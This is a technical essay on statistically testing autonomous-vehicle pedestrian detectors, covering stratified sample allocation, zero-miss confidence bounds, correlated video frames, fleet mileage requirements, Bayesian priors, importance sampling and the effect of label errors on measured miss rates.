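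Ê = (1/N) × Σ ẑᵢ (all cases) + (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ) / πᵢ (labelled cases).

Suppose the predictions average 0.6% over the whole log, and the labelled cases show that the real miss rate is 0.185 percentage points higher than predicted. The estimate is then 0.785%. Bad predictions don't bias the estimate, provided they were made without using the sampled labels, because adding the measured difference corrects for them. But they can make it less precise, and the method improves precision only when the prediction errors vary less than the misses themselves.

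### Dividing 3,000 encounters among the conditions

Suppose the team can afford to label 3,000 encounters for Model 1, which misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day, 4% on unlit roads and 40% in glare. It could divide them by one of three standard rules:

- Proportional allocation gives each stratum its share of encounters, nₕ = n × Wₕ. A simple random sample produces roughly the same division by chance.
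- Neyman allocation also takes account of how much the outcomes vary within a stratum. It sets nₕ = n × WₕSₕ / Σ WₕSₕ, where Sₕ = √(Eₕ(1 − Eₕ)) is the standard deviation. No other division of the same n gives a smaller standard error for the overall miss rate.
- Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number.

The table shows the results, with a compromise added. Standard errors are in percentage points.

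| Allocation | Day cases | Night cases | Glare cases | SE, night | SE, glare | SE, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2,910 | 75 | 15 | 2.3 | 12.6 | 0.15 |
| Neyman | 2,709 | 194 | 97 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 0.14 |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| Compromise | 2,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.15 |

Fifteen glare cases are too few to distinguish Model 1 from Model 2. If a model missed 6 of the 15, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from 16% to 68%, which includes the true rates of both Model 1 (40%) and Model 2 (60%).

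Neyman allocation raises the number of glare cases to 97, because outcomes in glare vary about seven times as much as outcomes by day. It adds no more because an error of 10 points in the glare estimate moves the overall miss rate by only 0.05 points, so further glare cases would do little to improve the estimate of the average. But the claim to be shown is that Eₕ ≤ rₕ in every stratum, and equal allocation is far better for that. It cuts the standard error in glare to less than a third of what Neyman allocation gives, though it makes the standard error of the average more than 50% larger.

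The same conflict arises in assessing the accuracy of maps. *Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling* (Stehman, 2012) covers maps with two classes, "change" and "no change", where change is rare. Neyman allocation was better for estimating overall accuracy and the total area of change. Equal allocation worked well for estimating "user's accuracy", the fraction of places mapped as changed that really had changed, which is called precision in detection work. When the strata are the map's own classes, user's accuracy is the accuracy within one stratum. Stehman describes these estimation goals as competing objectives and extends the result to any two-class problem in which one class is relatively rare.

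In this example the conflict is mild. The compromise in the table has 33 times as many glare cases as proportional allocation, but its overall standard error is only about 1.5% larger. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of cases, so 2,000 daytime cases are nearly as good as 2,910. Olofsson and colleagues also recommend a compromise, giving rare classes more than their proportional share but less than an equal one. They suggest 50 to 100 cases for each rare class, with the rest divided in proportion to area.

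For a safety claim, it makes more sense to start from the strata. The team would first give each condition the number of cases needed to meet its own requirement, then use any remaining cases to improve the estimate of the average. For maps with several objectives, Tyukavina and colleagues similarly suggest calculating how many cases each objective needs in each stratum and taking the largest number. They consider 50 cases per stratum a reasonable minimum, but in glare that would leave a standard error of 7 points, which is probably too coarse for most safety requirements. They also point out that a sample's precision depends on how many cases it contains and hardly at all on the fraction of the population sampled. A sample of 1,000 glare encounters is therefore about as informative when the log contains 50,000 of them as when it contains 50 million.

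A poor allocation makes estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, as long as every stratum is sampled. Neyman's formula can leave a stratum out, because it needs the miss rates before the test has measured them. In a worked example by Tyukavina and colleagues on forest loss in Nepal, a pilot study checked 100 points in each of six strata. It found no loss in undisturbed forest, which covered 18% of the country, so the formula assigned that stratum no points in the main sample. Replacing the observed zero with a guess of 0.01% gave it 22 points.

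The same could easily happen with the detector. In a pilot study of 50 daytime encounters, Model 1 has a 78% chance of detecting every pedestrian. If it did, the daytime results would show no variation and the formula would assign daytime no test encounters, even though 62% of Model 1's misses happen by day.

### Using predictions to save labels

A team can also group images into strata by how difficult each one is expected to be for the model. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested how many labels this saves. They measured the accuracy of a version of CLIP, the image-and-caption model mentioned earlier, on 34 classification tasks. For each unlabelled image, they predicted the chance that CLIP's answer was right, using either CLIP's own confidence or a larger model's. They grouped the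 images into ten strata with similar predictions, sampled from each stratum and compared the estimate's error with that of simple random sampling.

The savings varied widely between datasets. The paper reports that the methods needed about ten times fewer labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects, and about five times fewer on photographs of cars. They saved no labels on DMLab Frames, which consists of scenes from a simulated maze. In the detailed results for CIFAR-10, however, the best method cut the mean squared error to a fifth, which is equivalent to needing five times fewer labels. Results were just as uneven on the tasks that resemble safety-critical uses. With proportional allocation and the larger model's predictions, adjusted to match observed accuracy, the error fell by 53% for German traffic signs, but by only 12% for judging distance in driving scenes,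 3% for eye disease and 1% for tumour tissue. Grouping the images by appearance reduced the error on the distance task more, by 31%.

The method works when the predictions separate the images the model gets right from those it gets wrong. CLIP had no special training for these tasks, so the method might save more labels with a purpose-built detector. However, a detector outputs no confidence score for a pedestrian it misses, so the prediction has to come from another source, such as a second detector or the angle of the sun. Fogliato and colleagues also warn that predictions may be poor on data unlike the training data. The method would then save the fewest labels in conditions like glare, where labels are hardest to get.

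Proportional allocation across the predicted-difficulty strata is the recommended safe default. Neyman allocation sometimes did better, but with unadjusted predictions it could be worse than not stratifying, increasing the error by as much as 55% on DMLab Frames. These results are all for estimating a single average, but a team that needs a miss rate for glare could still use the method within the glare stratum.

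Another approach is to learn the variation during the test. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, propose an adaptive rule that chooses one case at a time:

1. Label a few cases in every stratum, at least two in each.
2. For each stratum, work out which values of the variance are plausible given the labels so far, and draw one of them at random.
3. Calculate how much one more label would reduce the variance of the overall estimate. With a drawn variance of σ̃ₕ², a stratum of Nₕ units and nₕ labels so far, the reduction is proportional to Nₕ²σ̃ₕ² / (nₕ(nₕ + 1)).
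4. Label a case from the stratum with the largest reduction, update, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The random draw in step 2 guards against the empty-stratum problem. A stratum with two labels and no errors might still have a high variance, so the draw will occasionally be high and the stratum will get another label. A greedy rule that uses the current estimate directly might never sample that stratum again.

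In simulations with five strata and error rates from 2% to 35%, the mean squared error of TS-Neyman stayed within about 15% of that of the ideal allocation, which uses the true variances. Equal allocation had a mean squared error 36% to 49% higher than the ideal, and the greedy rule's was 5 to 79 times as high as the ideal. The researchers also replayed the test on real online comments that a text classifier had labelled, with strata based on the classifier's confidence. Out of a budget of 2,000 labels, the ideal allocation gave 703 to the fifth of comments the classifier was least confident about, TS-Neyman gave 695 and the greedy rule gave 1,506.

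These tests didn't involve images, and choosing cases one by one is awkward when a contractor labels them in bulk. A more basic limitation is that TS-Neyman gradually approaches the Neyman allocation, so for Model 1 even a perfect run would end with around 97 glare cases. Morikawa and colleagues recognise that optimising one average can leave little of the budget for groups that matter for safety, and advise setting a minimum number of cases for each stratum.

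### When the mix in use differs from the mix in the test

Testers can correct for a different mix of conditions without testing again. They keep the miss rates they measured and replace the old shares with the new ones, W′ₕ:

Ê′ = Σ W′ₕ × êₕ.

Suppose Model 1's maker begins selling cars in a northern country where 88% of encounters happen by day, 10% on unlit roads at night and 2% in low-sun glare. The expected miss rate rises from 0.785% to 0.44% + 0.40% + 0.80% = 1.64%. The standard error of the new figure is 0.21 percentage points if testers originally used equal allocation and 0.36 if they used proportional allocation, which was based on the old mix.

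A related technique, post-stratification, corrects for chance differences between the sample's mix of conditions and the known shares. A simple random sample of 3,000 should contain 15 glare cases but might contain 22, and the extra seven would raise the overall miss rate because the model does so badly in glare. Testers can sort the sample into strata afterwards and weight each stratum by its known share. Olofsson and colleagues recommend this for simple random samples because it usually improves precision. It can't add glare cases to the sample, so it can't replace stratifying in advance when the claim is about glare.

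Reweighting assumes that the miss rate within each stratum stays the same, and it most often fails because that assumption is false. The detector discussed earlier had a 4% miss rate at night, which combined 1% on lit roads with 16% on unlit ones. In a rural area where night-time encounters are evenly split between the two, the rate is 8.5%. If the team recorded only "night", it would apply the 4% to the rural area, and changing the weights for day and night would not reveal the mistake. The fleet with the clean windscreens has the same problem, since its 15% miss rate in glare stays at 15% however much weight glare receives.

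The method also fails when a condition has no test cases, because there is no miss rate to multiply by the new share. A condition with only a few cases is nearly as bad, since a larger weight magnifies the uncertainty in its miss rate. The new shares are also estimates, often taken from weather records or traffic counts, although the share of pedestrian encounters is what matters. The miss rates for individual strata are therefore safer to use in a new market than the total.

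### How far test sites should be from training sites

A model may do better in places it saw during training, and researchers disagree about whether it should therefore be tested in other places. The disagreement is mostly about cross-validation, in which a team repeatedly trains a model on part of its labelled data and tests it on the rest. Ordinary cross-validation holds out random cases, while spatial cross-validation holds out whole regions or leaves a gap between training and test sites. *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (Rolf, 2023) cites a paper on each side. Meyer and co-authors wrote in 2019 that spatial cross-validation is essential for preventing over-optimistic results. Wadoux and co-authors wrote in 2021 that such methods "have no theoretical underpinning and should not be used for assessing map accuracy".

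The argument for separating test sites from training sites is that field data are usually clustered. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models*, agree that an unbiased estimate of map accuracy requires a probability sample, but say that ecologists rarely have one. Their field sites are usually concentrated in a few well-studied areas. If a team holds out random sites from such a cluster, each test site has a training site close by, and the test mostly measures how well the model reproduces its training data. When Meyer and colleagues mapped the number of plant species across South America, random cross-validation gave much better scores than a version that matched the distances between test and training sites to the distances expected in use. Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026), in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale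 EO products*, a guide for map-makers, warn that neighbouring satellite image tiles overlap, so a split by tile can accidentally put the same ground in both sets. They want validation regions kept out of training entirely.

Tyukavina and colleagues, by contrast, see no need to separate training and test sites if the two sets of labels were collected independently, because the finished map includes the training sites and people will use it there too. If testers exclude those sites and a buffer around them, the result is valid only for the rest of the map. Rolf explains that holding out whole regions can also underestimate a model's performance, because it forces the model to extrapolate further than it would in use.

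The two sides are largely measuring different things. A probability sample measures how accurate a map is over the area it covers, while spatial separation measures how well a model performs in a new area. Rolf reaches much the same conclusion and asks researchers to state which kind of performance they have measured. The two sides still disagree about what to do without a probability sample. In that case, the argument for matching the distances between test and training locations to those expected in use seems stronger than the argument for either a random split or the widest possible gap.

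A car will drive down its training streets again, so those streets belong in the sampling frame. But unlike the places on a map, the encounters recorded there will not recur, so the test should exclude training recordings and other recordings from the same drives. The CEOS protocol makes a similar exception when training and test labels come from the same cluster, such as a single high-resolution image, and advises using each cluster for only one purpose.

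Testers can also stratify by distance from the training data. Suppose 90% of encounters with pedestrians will happen in cities the model trained on, where it misses 1% of them, and 10% in new cities, where it misses 4%. A random split of the existing recordings would give a miss rate of 1%, and a test that held out whole cities would give 4%. The overall rate in use would be 1.3%, but a buyer in a new city needs the 4% figure.

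## How much testing a rare condition needs

A random sample of encounters in low-sun glare supports a claim about how the model performs in glare, but the sample's size limits how strong that claim can be. Fifteen encounters are too few to distinguish a model that misses two in five pedestrians from one that misses three in five. Safety requirements set far lower miss rates, and a good model will miss very few pedestrians during a test. The simplest result to analyse is one with no misses.

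### A test without a single miss

If a model's true miss rate in some condition is p, and testers draw n encounters independently, the model detects every pedestrian with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) and n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a miss rate of 1%, n is 298.1, so testers need 299 encounters without a miss. A model with a true miss rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 less than 5% of the time. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 encounters without a miss. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the upper bound on the miss rate after n such encounters is roughly 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this shortcut, when n is above 30, to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications so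 far.

Collecting these cases at random takes a lot of labelling. If glare accounts for 0.5% of encounters, a team that labels encounters as they come needs 299 / 0.005 = 59,800 to expect 299 in glare, and about 66,000 to be 95% sure of getting that many. Reserving part of the test budget for glare avoids most of this labelling. The stratified estimator corrects for the resulting uneven mix, so the test set does not have to match how often each situation occurs, although *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues that critical and normal situations should appear in those proportions.

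A test that allows no misses also fails many good models. A model with a true miss rate of 0.2%, five times better than a 1% requirement, has only a 55% chance of getting through 299 encounters. Testers can improve its chances by allowing a few misses in a larger sample:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Chance that a model with a 0.2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
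| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |
| 9 | about 1,570 | 99.8% |

In every row, a model that misses 1% passes no more than 5% of the time. This holds only if testers choose the row before the test. If they start a fresh run of 299 whenever the model misses someone, that same model has a 14% chance of passing within three attempts.

For samples with no errors, the CEOS mapping protocol by Tyukavina and colleagues gives smaller upper limits of 2.3% for 100 cases, 4.5% for 50 and 10.9% for 20. The formula above gives 3.0%, 5.8% and 13.9%. The protocol describes its figures as 95% limits, but they match the same formula with 0.10 in place of 0.05, which makes them 90% bounds. The protocol attributes them to a published method for two-sided intervals. At 95% confidence, however, that method includes in the interval every error rate at which the observed result has more than a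 5% chance, so it can't give an upper limit below 2.95% for 100 cases.

A map with an error rate just above 2.3% would get 100 out of 100 cases right about 10% of the time, and the interval would then exclude the true rate. *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001) sets out the traditional definition, under which a 95% interval must contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. A team that mistook 90% bounds for 95% bounds would stop at 230 glare encounters instead of 299.

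### Frames from the same drive

These counts assume independent cases, and frames of video usually aren't independent. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in automated driving, contrasts two causes of error in locating an oncoming car. Interference from rain can be treated as random from frame to frame, but a car surface that reflects poorly causes the same error every time. Low sun probably causes repeated errors too, since it can stay in front of the camera for the length of a street.

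The design effect measures how much this repetition costs. It is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate, compared with a simple random sample of the same size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. For clusters of equal size,

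D = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of cases per cluster and r is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If r is 0, frames from one drive are no more alike than frames from different drives. If r is 1, every frame in a drive has the same outcome. Dividing the number of cases by D gives the effective sample size.

With 100 frames per drive and a correlation of 0.3 between frames from the same drive, the design effect D is 30.7, so 3,000 frames from 30 drives are equivalent to about 98 independent frames. Taking ten times as many frames from the same 30 drives would raise that number to just under 100. Spreading the original 3,000 frames over 300 drives, ten from each, would raise it to about 811.

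What upper bound should a team report if the model makes no errors in those 3,000 frames? *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only a first approximation. It recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The answer depends heavily on the method:

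| Treatment of 3,000 error-free frames from 30 drives | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 independent cases | 0.1% |
| Beta-binomial model with r = 0.3 | 1.1% |
| Effective sample size of 98 | 3.0% |
| 30 cases, one per drive | 9.5% |

The first row is wrong unless the frames are independent. The last row needs no assumption about correlation within drives. If 30 randomly chosen drives contain no miss, at most 9.5% of all drives would contain one in a similar sample of frames, and the miss rate can't exceed that share. The two middle rows depend on r, which can't be estimated from an error-free test because there are no misses to compare. The formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) has the same limitation. It adjusts the standard error by summing how far scores in the same cluster deviate together from the average, and that sum is zero when every case is a success.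 The team has to estimate r from other tests in which the model did miss people.

In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, Broska and Howes (2026) used 67,062 frames from 2,266 Japanese news broadcasts to estimate how often the prime minister was on screen, combining a face recogniser's output with human labels for some of the frames. The recogniser's errors had a correlation of 0.50 within a broadcast. Confidence intervals that ignored this correlation were a third to a sixth as wide as they should have been, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of simulated studies. Intervals that allowed for clustering contained it in 93% to 95% of studies, except in one setting with few labelled broadcasts, where they contained it in 88%.

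The choice of frames to label also affected precision. When the researchers labelled 5% of the frames, the typical error was nearly twice as large if they labelled whole broadcasts as if they spread the labels across all broadcasts. Labelling a whole drive may still be cheaper per frame, so a team has to weigh cost against precision.

A single frame is often the wrong unit for counting tests. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the vehicle in more than about 75% of frames did not reduce collisions further. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more. For a pedestrian detector, a better test case is a whole encounter, which the model fails if it doesn't detect the person in time for the car to brake. Encounters on the same drive share a windscreen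 and a sun angle, so their results may be correlated. With ten encounters per drive and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect D is 1.9, and by the effective-sample-size approximation a team would need about 570 encounters from 57 drives to match 299 independent ones.

### How far a whole vehicle would have to drive

The same arithmetic gives far larger numbers for a whole vehicle, because fatal crashes are so rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, human drivers in the United States were involved in crashes that killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as a trial, the zero-failure formula requires 275 million miles without a death to show that autonomous cars have a rate no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars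 driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Those miles rule out only a worse rate, and stronger claims need many more. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. For an 80% chance of detecting that cars are safer than human drivers, developers would need 11 billion miles if the cars are 20% safer and 215 billion if they are 5% safer. These figures are optimistic because they treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone.

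A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the distance in about six weeks (Kalra, 2016, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*). Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has since reported 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). That is almost exactly the RAND figure, but the RAND calculation requires all those miles to be free of deaths. It also assumes a constant failure rate, while a company keeps changing its software.

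Counting a more common event reduces the testing needed. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report on a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal. Kalra and Paddock's figure for reported crashes is 1.6 million crash-free miles. By July 2026, an independent study of roughly 50 million Waymo miles had found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Over 50 million miles, those rates give about 64 crashes for Waymo and 203 for human drivers, a clear difference. Crashes are a weaker substitute for deaths when pedestrians are involved, though, because seat belts and airbags don't protect them.

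Large mileage totals also shrink quickly when divided by condition. Waymo's total through December 2025 was 170.7 million miles, of which 6.3% were in Austin, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Even with no deaths, Austin's 10.8 million miles could only show that the death rate is below 28 per 100 million miles, a limit about 26 times the human average.

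Glare is rarer still. If it accounts for 0.5% of miles, a fleet would have to drive 55 billion miles to collect 275 million in glare, which would take RAND's 100 cars 2,500 years. Comparing crash rates also becomes uninformative, because 50 million miles would include only 250,000 in glare, in which we would expect one crash at the average human rate. By contrast, 299 independent encounters with pedestrians in glare are enough to test a 1% miss rate, because missed pedestrians are far more common than deaths. The perception test is therefore practical, but estimating a death rate from its result requires evidence about how often a miss leads to a collision.

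### Claims about many conditions at once

An operational design domain with 50 strata needs 50 tests, but showing that every stratum meets its requirement doesn't require making each test stricter. Statisticians usually do that when they run many tests, because the chance of at least one lucky result grows. Here, the model passes overall only if every stratum passes. If the claim is false, at least one stratum falls short, and that stratum passes its own test at most 5% of the time. A false claim therefore gets through at most 5% of the time, however many strata there are. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test.

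A good model can easily fail. A model with a 0.2% miss rate everywhere has a 55% chance of passing one 299-case test, but practically no chance of passing 50 of them. If each stratum instead has about 1,570 cases and allows nine misses, the model has a 93% chance of passing all 50, but the whole test takes 78,500 cases instead of 14,950. The extra testing gives developers a strong reason to use fewer, coarser strata, so an assessor should ask why they drew the boundaries where they did.

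The exemption covers only the single claim that every stratum passes. If a team also publishes 50 separate upper bounds at 95% confidence, it should expect up to two or three of them to be too low. However, *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism. If 50 equally common strata each have 299 encounters and no misses, each has an upper bound of 1%, and averaging these gives an overall bound of 1%, whereas pooling all 14,950 encounters gives 0.02%.

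Searching for the strata that fail requires a correction for the number of tests. If a model exactly meets its requirement in all 50 strata, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a failure, there is a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so testers report a failure only if a model that meets the requirement would do that badly less than 0.1% of the time. But a stricter threshold misses more real failures, which is usually the worse mistake in safety work. A team can instead use a lenient threshold to pick out suspicious strata, then test those again on new encounters.

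New encounters matter because the stratum with the worst of many noisy scores usually looks worse than it is, as with slice discovery. Among 50 strata that each have a true miss rate of 5% and 100 test encounters, the worst will typically show a miss rate of about 10%. If engineers then retrain the model to fix that stratum and test it again, the measured rate will probably drop back towards 5% even if the retraining did nothing.

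### Borrowing strength from similar conditions

A hierarchical model reduces this noise by estimating the strata together. It assumes that similar strata have similar miss rates, and pulls each stratum's own result towards the average of its group. Government statisticians use the same idea, under the name small-area estimation, for districts in which a survey reached only a few people. A simple version is

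combined estimate = (misses in the stratum + k × group average) / (n + k),

where k is the number of cases that the group's information is worth. The more the strata differ from one another, the smaller k is.

Suppose a model misses 4% of pedestrians on average over a group of wet-weather strata, and the rates differ by about two percentage points from one stratum to another. That makes k about 100. The formula then gives these results for three possible strata:

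| Encounters | Misses | Stratum's own miss rate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 5.8% |
| 400 | 60 | 15% | 12.8% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 10.0% |

In the first row, three misses in 20 could easily be bad luck, so the estimate moves most of the way to the average. The second row has enough data that the estimate stays closer to the stratum's observed miss rate.

The third row illustrates the main objection. If low sun on a wet road really does blind the camera, the true miss rate may be around 40%, and the statistical model has smoothed the estimate down to 10%. A safety test should find isolated failures like this. In that case the assumption of similarity is wrong for this stratum, and 20 encounters are too few to outweigh it.

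Statisticians can check for such cases by calculating how often a stratum that belonged to its group would have at least as many misses. Eight or more misses in 20 would occur in about one ordinary stratum in 50,000, so this one would stand out. But three or more would occur in about 6% of ordinary strata, so a stratum with a true miss rate of 15% could pass the check and still get an estimate of 5.8%. It seems best to use hierarchical estimates to rank strata and decide where to collect more data, and to base the pass or fail decision on each stratum's own encounters.

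### Using evidence from before the test

Test engineers often know something about a model before testing it in glare, for example from an earlier version. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible miss rates, and update it with the test results. When a test contains no misses, the prior has a large influence. Even two standard priors meant to express ignorance give different results. It takes 298 encounters without a miss to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1% with a uniform prior, but only about 190 with the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to very low and very high rates.

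Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, see such conflicts as a reason to put real information into the prior. They also warn that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when used in later calculations, and advise analysts to be "candid" rather than "conservative". This is good advice for choosing between two designs, where exaggerating one risk can lead to the wrong choice, but it is harder to accept for a safety approval, because the developer usually supplies the prior and benefits if it is optimistic.

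Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise. The assessor states only a limited belief, and the method then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with it. For example, an assessor might be 80% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.1%. For a claim that the rate is no more than 1%, the least favourable prior puts 80% of the probability at exactly 0.1% and the other 20% just above 1%. After n encounters without a miss, the odds in favour of the claim are

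(0.8 × 0.999ⁿ) / (0.2 × 0.99ⁿ).

An assessor who starts with 80% confidence reaches 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, after 173 encounters. Starting from 50% takes 326 encounters, and starting from 30% takes 419. Prior evidence reduces the testing needed only when it is already quite strong, and someone has to justify the 80%.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies a more detailed version of this approach to software that monitors an autonomous vehicle and decides when to intervene. The paper shows that if a log records failures without distinguishing misses from false alarms, even someone who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. It also acknowledges that successive decisions in a vehicle are only approximately independent.

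The same paper cites work that reuses evidence from an earlier version of the software, assuming the new version is an improvement. For a vision model, that assumption needs checking in each condition. Model 2 detects more pedestrians than Model 1 by day and overall, but fewer in glare. If Model 2 were an update to Model 1, counting Model 1's glare results as evidence for Model 2 would hide the decline.

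### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling makes a test more efficient by drawing difficult cases more often than they occur and giving each one less weight. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test, then

Ê = (1/n) × Σ zᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where zᵢ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The weights do the same job as the inverse inclusion probabilities in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, but the method also works when testers generate situations from a probability model, as in simulated weather.

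Suppose that in 2% of glare encounters the sun is directly ahead on a wet road, and a model misses 30% of pedestrians there but only 0.1% in other glare. Its overall miss rate in glare is then 0.70%. A random sample of 1,000 glare encounters would estimate that rate with a standard error of 0.26 percentage points. If testers instead draw half of the 1,000 cases from the wet-road situation, they weight each of those cases by 0.04 and each of the others by 1.96. The standard error falls to 0.15 points, about what a random sample of 3,300 would give.

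The estimated miss rate is only as accurate as the probabilities used as weights. If wet-road cases make up 4% of glare encounters instead of the assumed 2%, the true miss rate is 1.3%, but the test will still give an estimate of about 0.7%. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need well-specified priors, detailed data or validated simulation models.

Importance sampling can also leave out a danger that the testers didn't anticipate. Suppose 0.5% of glare encounters happen at tunnel exits, where the model misses everyone, but the sampling plan selects such a case only once in 20,000 draws. A test of 1,000 cases then has a 95% chance of including none. In that case, the estimated miss rate would omit half a percentage point of misses, and the standard error would not reflect the omission. Testers can limit this risk by drawing part of the sample at the natural frequencies.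 If a fifth of the 1,000 cases came from ordinary glare encounters, the chance of including at least one tunnel exit would rise from 5% to about 65%.

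## Checking labels and sensors: methods from satellite remote sensing

A test in low-sun glare can give the wrong miss rate even if it includes many independent, randomly drawn encounters. The people who labelled the images may have overlooked a pedestrian or marked a signpost as one. The driving log may record glare when cloud covered the sun. The camera may also have changed since the test, because its lens has aged or a supplier has replaced the sensor. Map-makers who work from satellite images have faced all of these problems, and the last is especially hard for them because nobody can bring the camera back to the laboratory.

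### How wrong labels distort a miss rate

Suppose a stratum contains 10,000 pedestrians and a detector misses 100 of them, a true miss rate of 1%. The labellers make 200 mistakes, so about 2% of the labels are wrong. The effect depends on the kind of mistake:

| What the labellers do | Apparent misses | Labelled pedestrians | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 100 | 10,000 | 1.00% |
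| Mark 200 posts and shadows as pedestrians, which the detector correctly ignores | 300 | 10,200 | 2.94% |
| Overlook 200 pedestrians, unrelated to the detector's misses | 98 | 9,800 | 1.00% |
| Overlook 200 pedestrians, including 80 of the 100 that the detector misses | 20 | 9,800 | 0.20% |

The same share of wrong labels can triple the measured miss rate or cut it to a fifth. A team that measures a 1% miss rate can't rule out a true rate of almost 3%, because the labellers may have overlooked 2% of the pedestrians and the detector may have missed every one of those.

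False pedestrian labels can also make a perfect detector fail the zero-miss test. If 2% of the labels in a 299-encounter test mark something that isn't a person, the detector will appear to miss about six people and have only a 0.2% chance of passing. Testers would probably recheck those six and correct the labels. Reviewing only the apparent misses removes false labels but never finds people whom both the labellers and the detector overlooked, so the measured miss rate can only go down. Testers also need to relabel a random sample of frames, including some in which neither the labellers nor the detector reported a person.

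The CEOS mapping protocol by Tyukavina and colleagues gives a similar example from the work of Giles Foody, one of its editors. A type of land covers 20% of a region, and a classifier finds 90% of it. Against reference labels that are 95% accurate, the classifier appears to find only 76.1%, so its apparent miss rate rises from 10% to 23.9%. The rest of the region is so large that mislabelling 5% of it creates many false examples. The classifier correctly rejects most of these, but the rejections are counted as misses. Label errors distort results most for rare classes. In an extreme case, with labels that are 80% accurate, a class that covers 0.5% of the map appears to cover 20.3%. Pedestrians are also a rare class, since a street contains far more posts, bins and shadows than people.

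As with a biased sample, adding more labels of the same quality doesn't remove the bias. Tyukavina and colleagues report that 100 labels with 99% accuracy can give a better estimate than 10,000 with 95% accuracy. For example, if a two-class map is right 90% of the time and the label errors are independent of the map's errors, the large set would give an accuracy of about 86%, four points too low. The small set would typically be off by about three points, mostly by chance. Neither set would be good enough for a detector with a 1% miss rate, though. A hundred cases are too few, and if even 1% of the labelled pedestrians weren't really there, the measured miss rate would roughly double. The label error rate has to be well below the miss rate that the test is meant to show.

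### Labels in fog and at night

According to Tyukavina and colleagues, label errors that are unrelated to a map's errors typically make the map look less accurate than it is, while errors shared by the labels and the map make it look more accurate. Fog and darkness probably produce shared errors because, like glare, they hide people from both labellers and detectors. If so, the test will overstate the model's accuracy most in the conditions where the model performs worst.

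Even without fog, experts who label images often disagree. Tyukavina and colleagues cite one study in which interpreters of satellite images disagreed on about 30% of cases and another in which they disagreed on up to 40%. In a third study, overall agreement was 88% but ranged from 94% for water to 46% for disturbed land. A single figure for label quality can therefore hide poor labels in one stratum, just as a single accuracy score can hide poor model performance in one.

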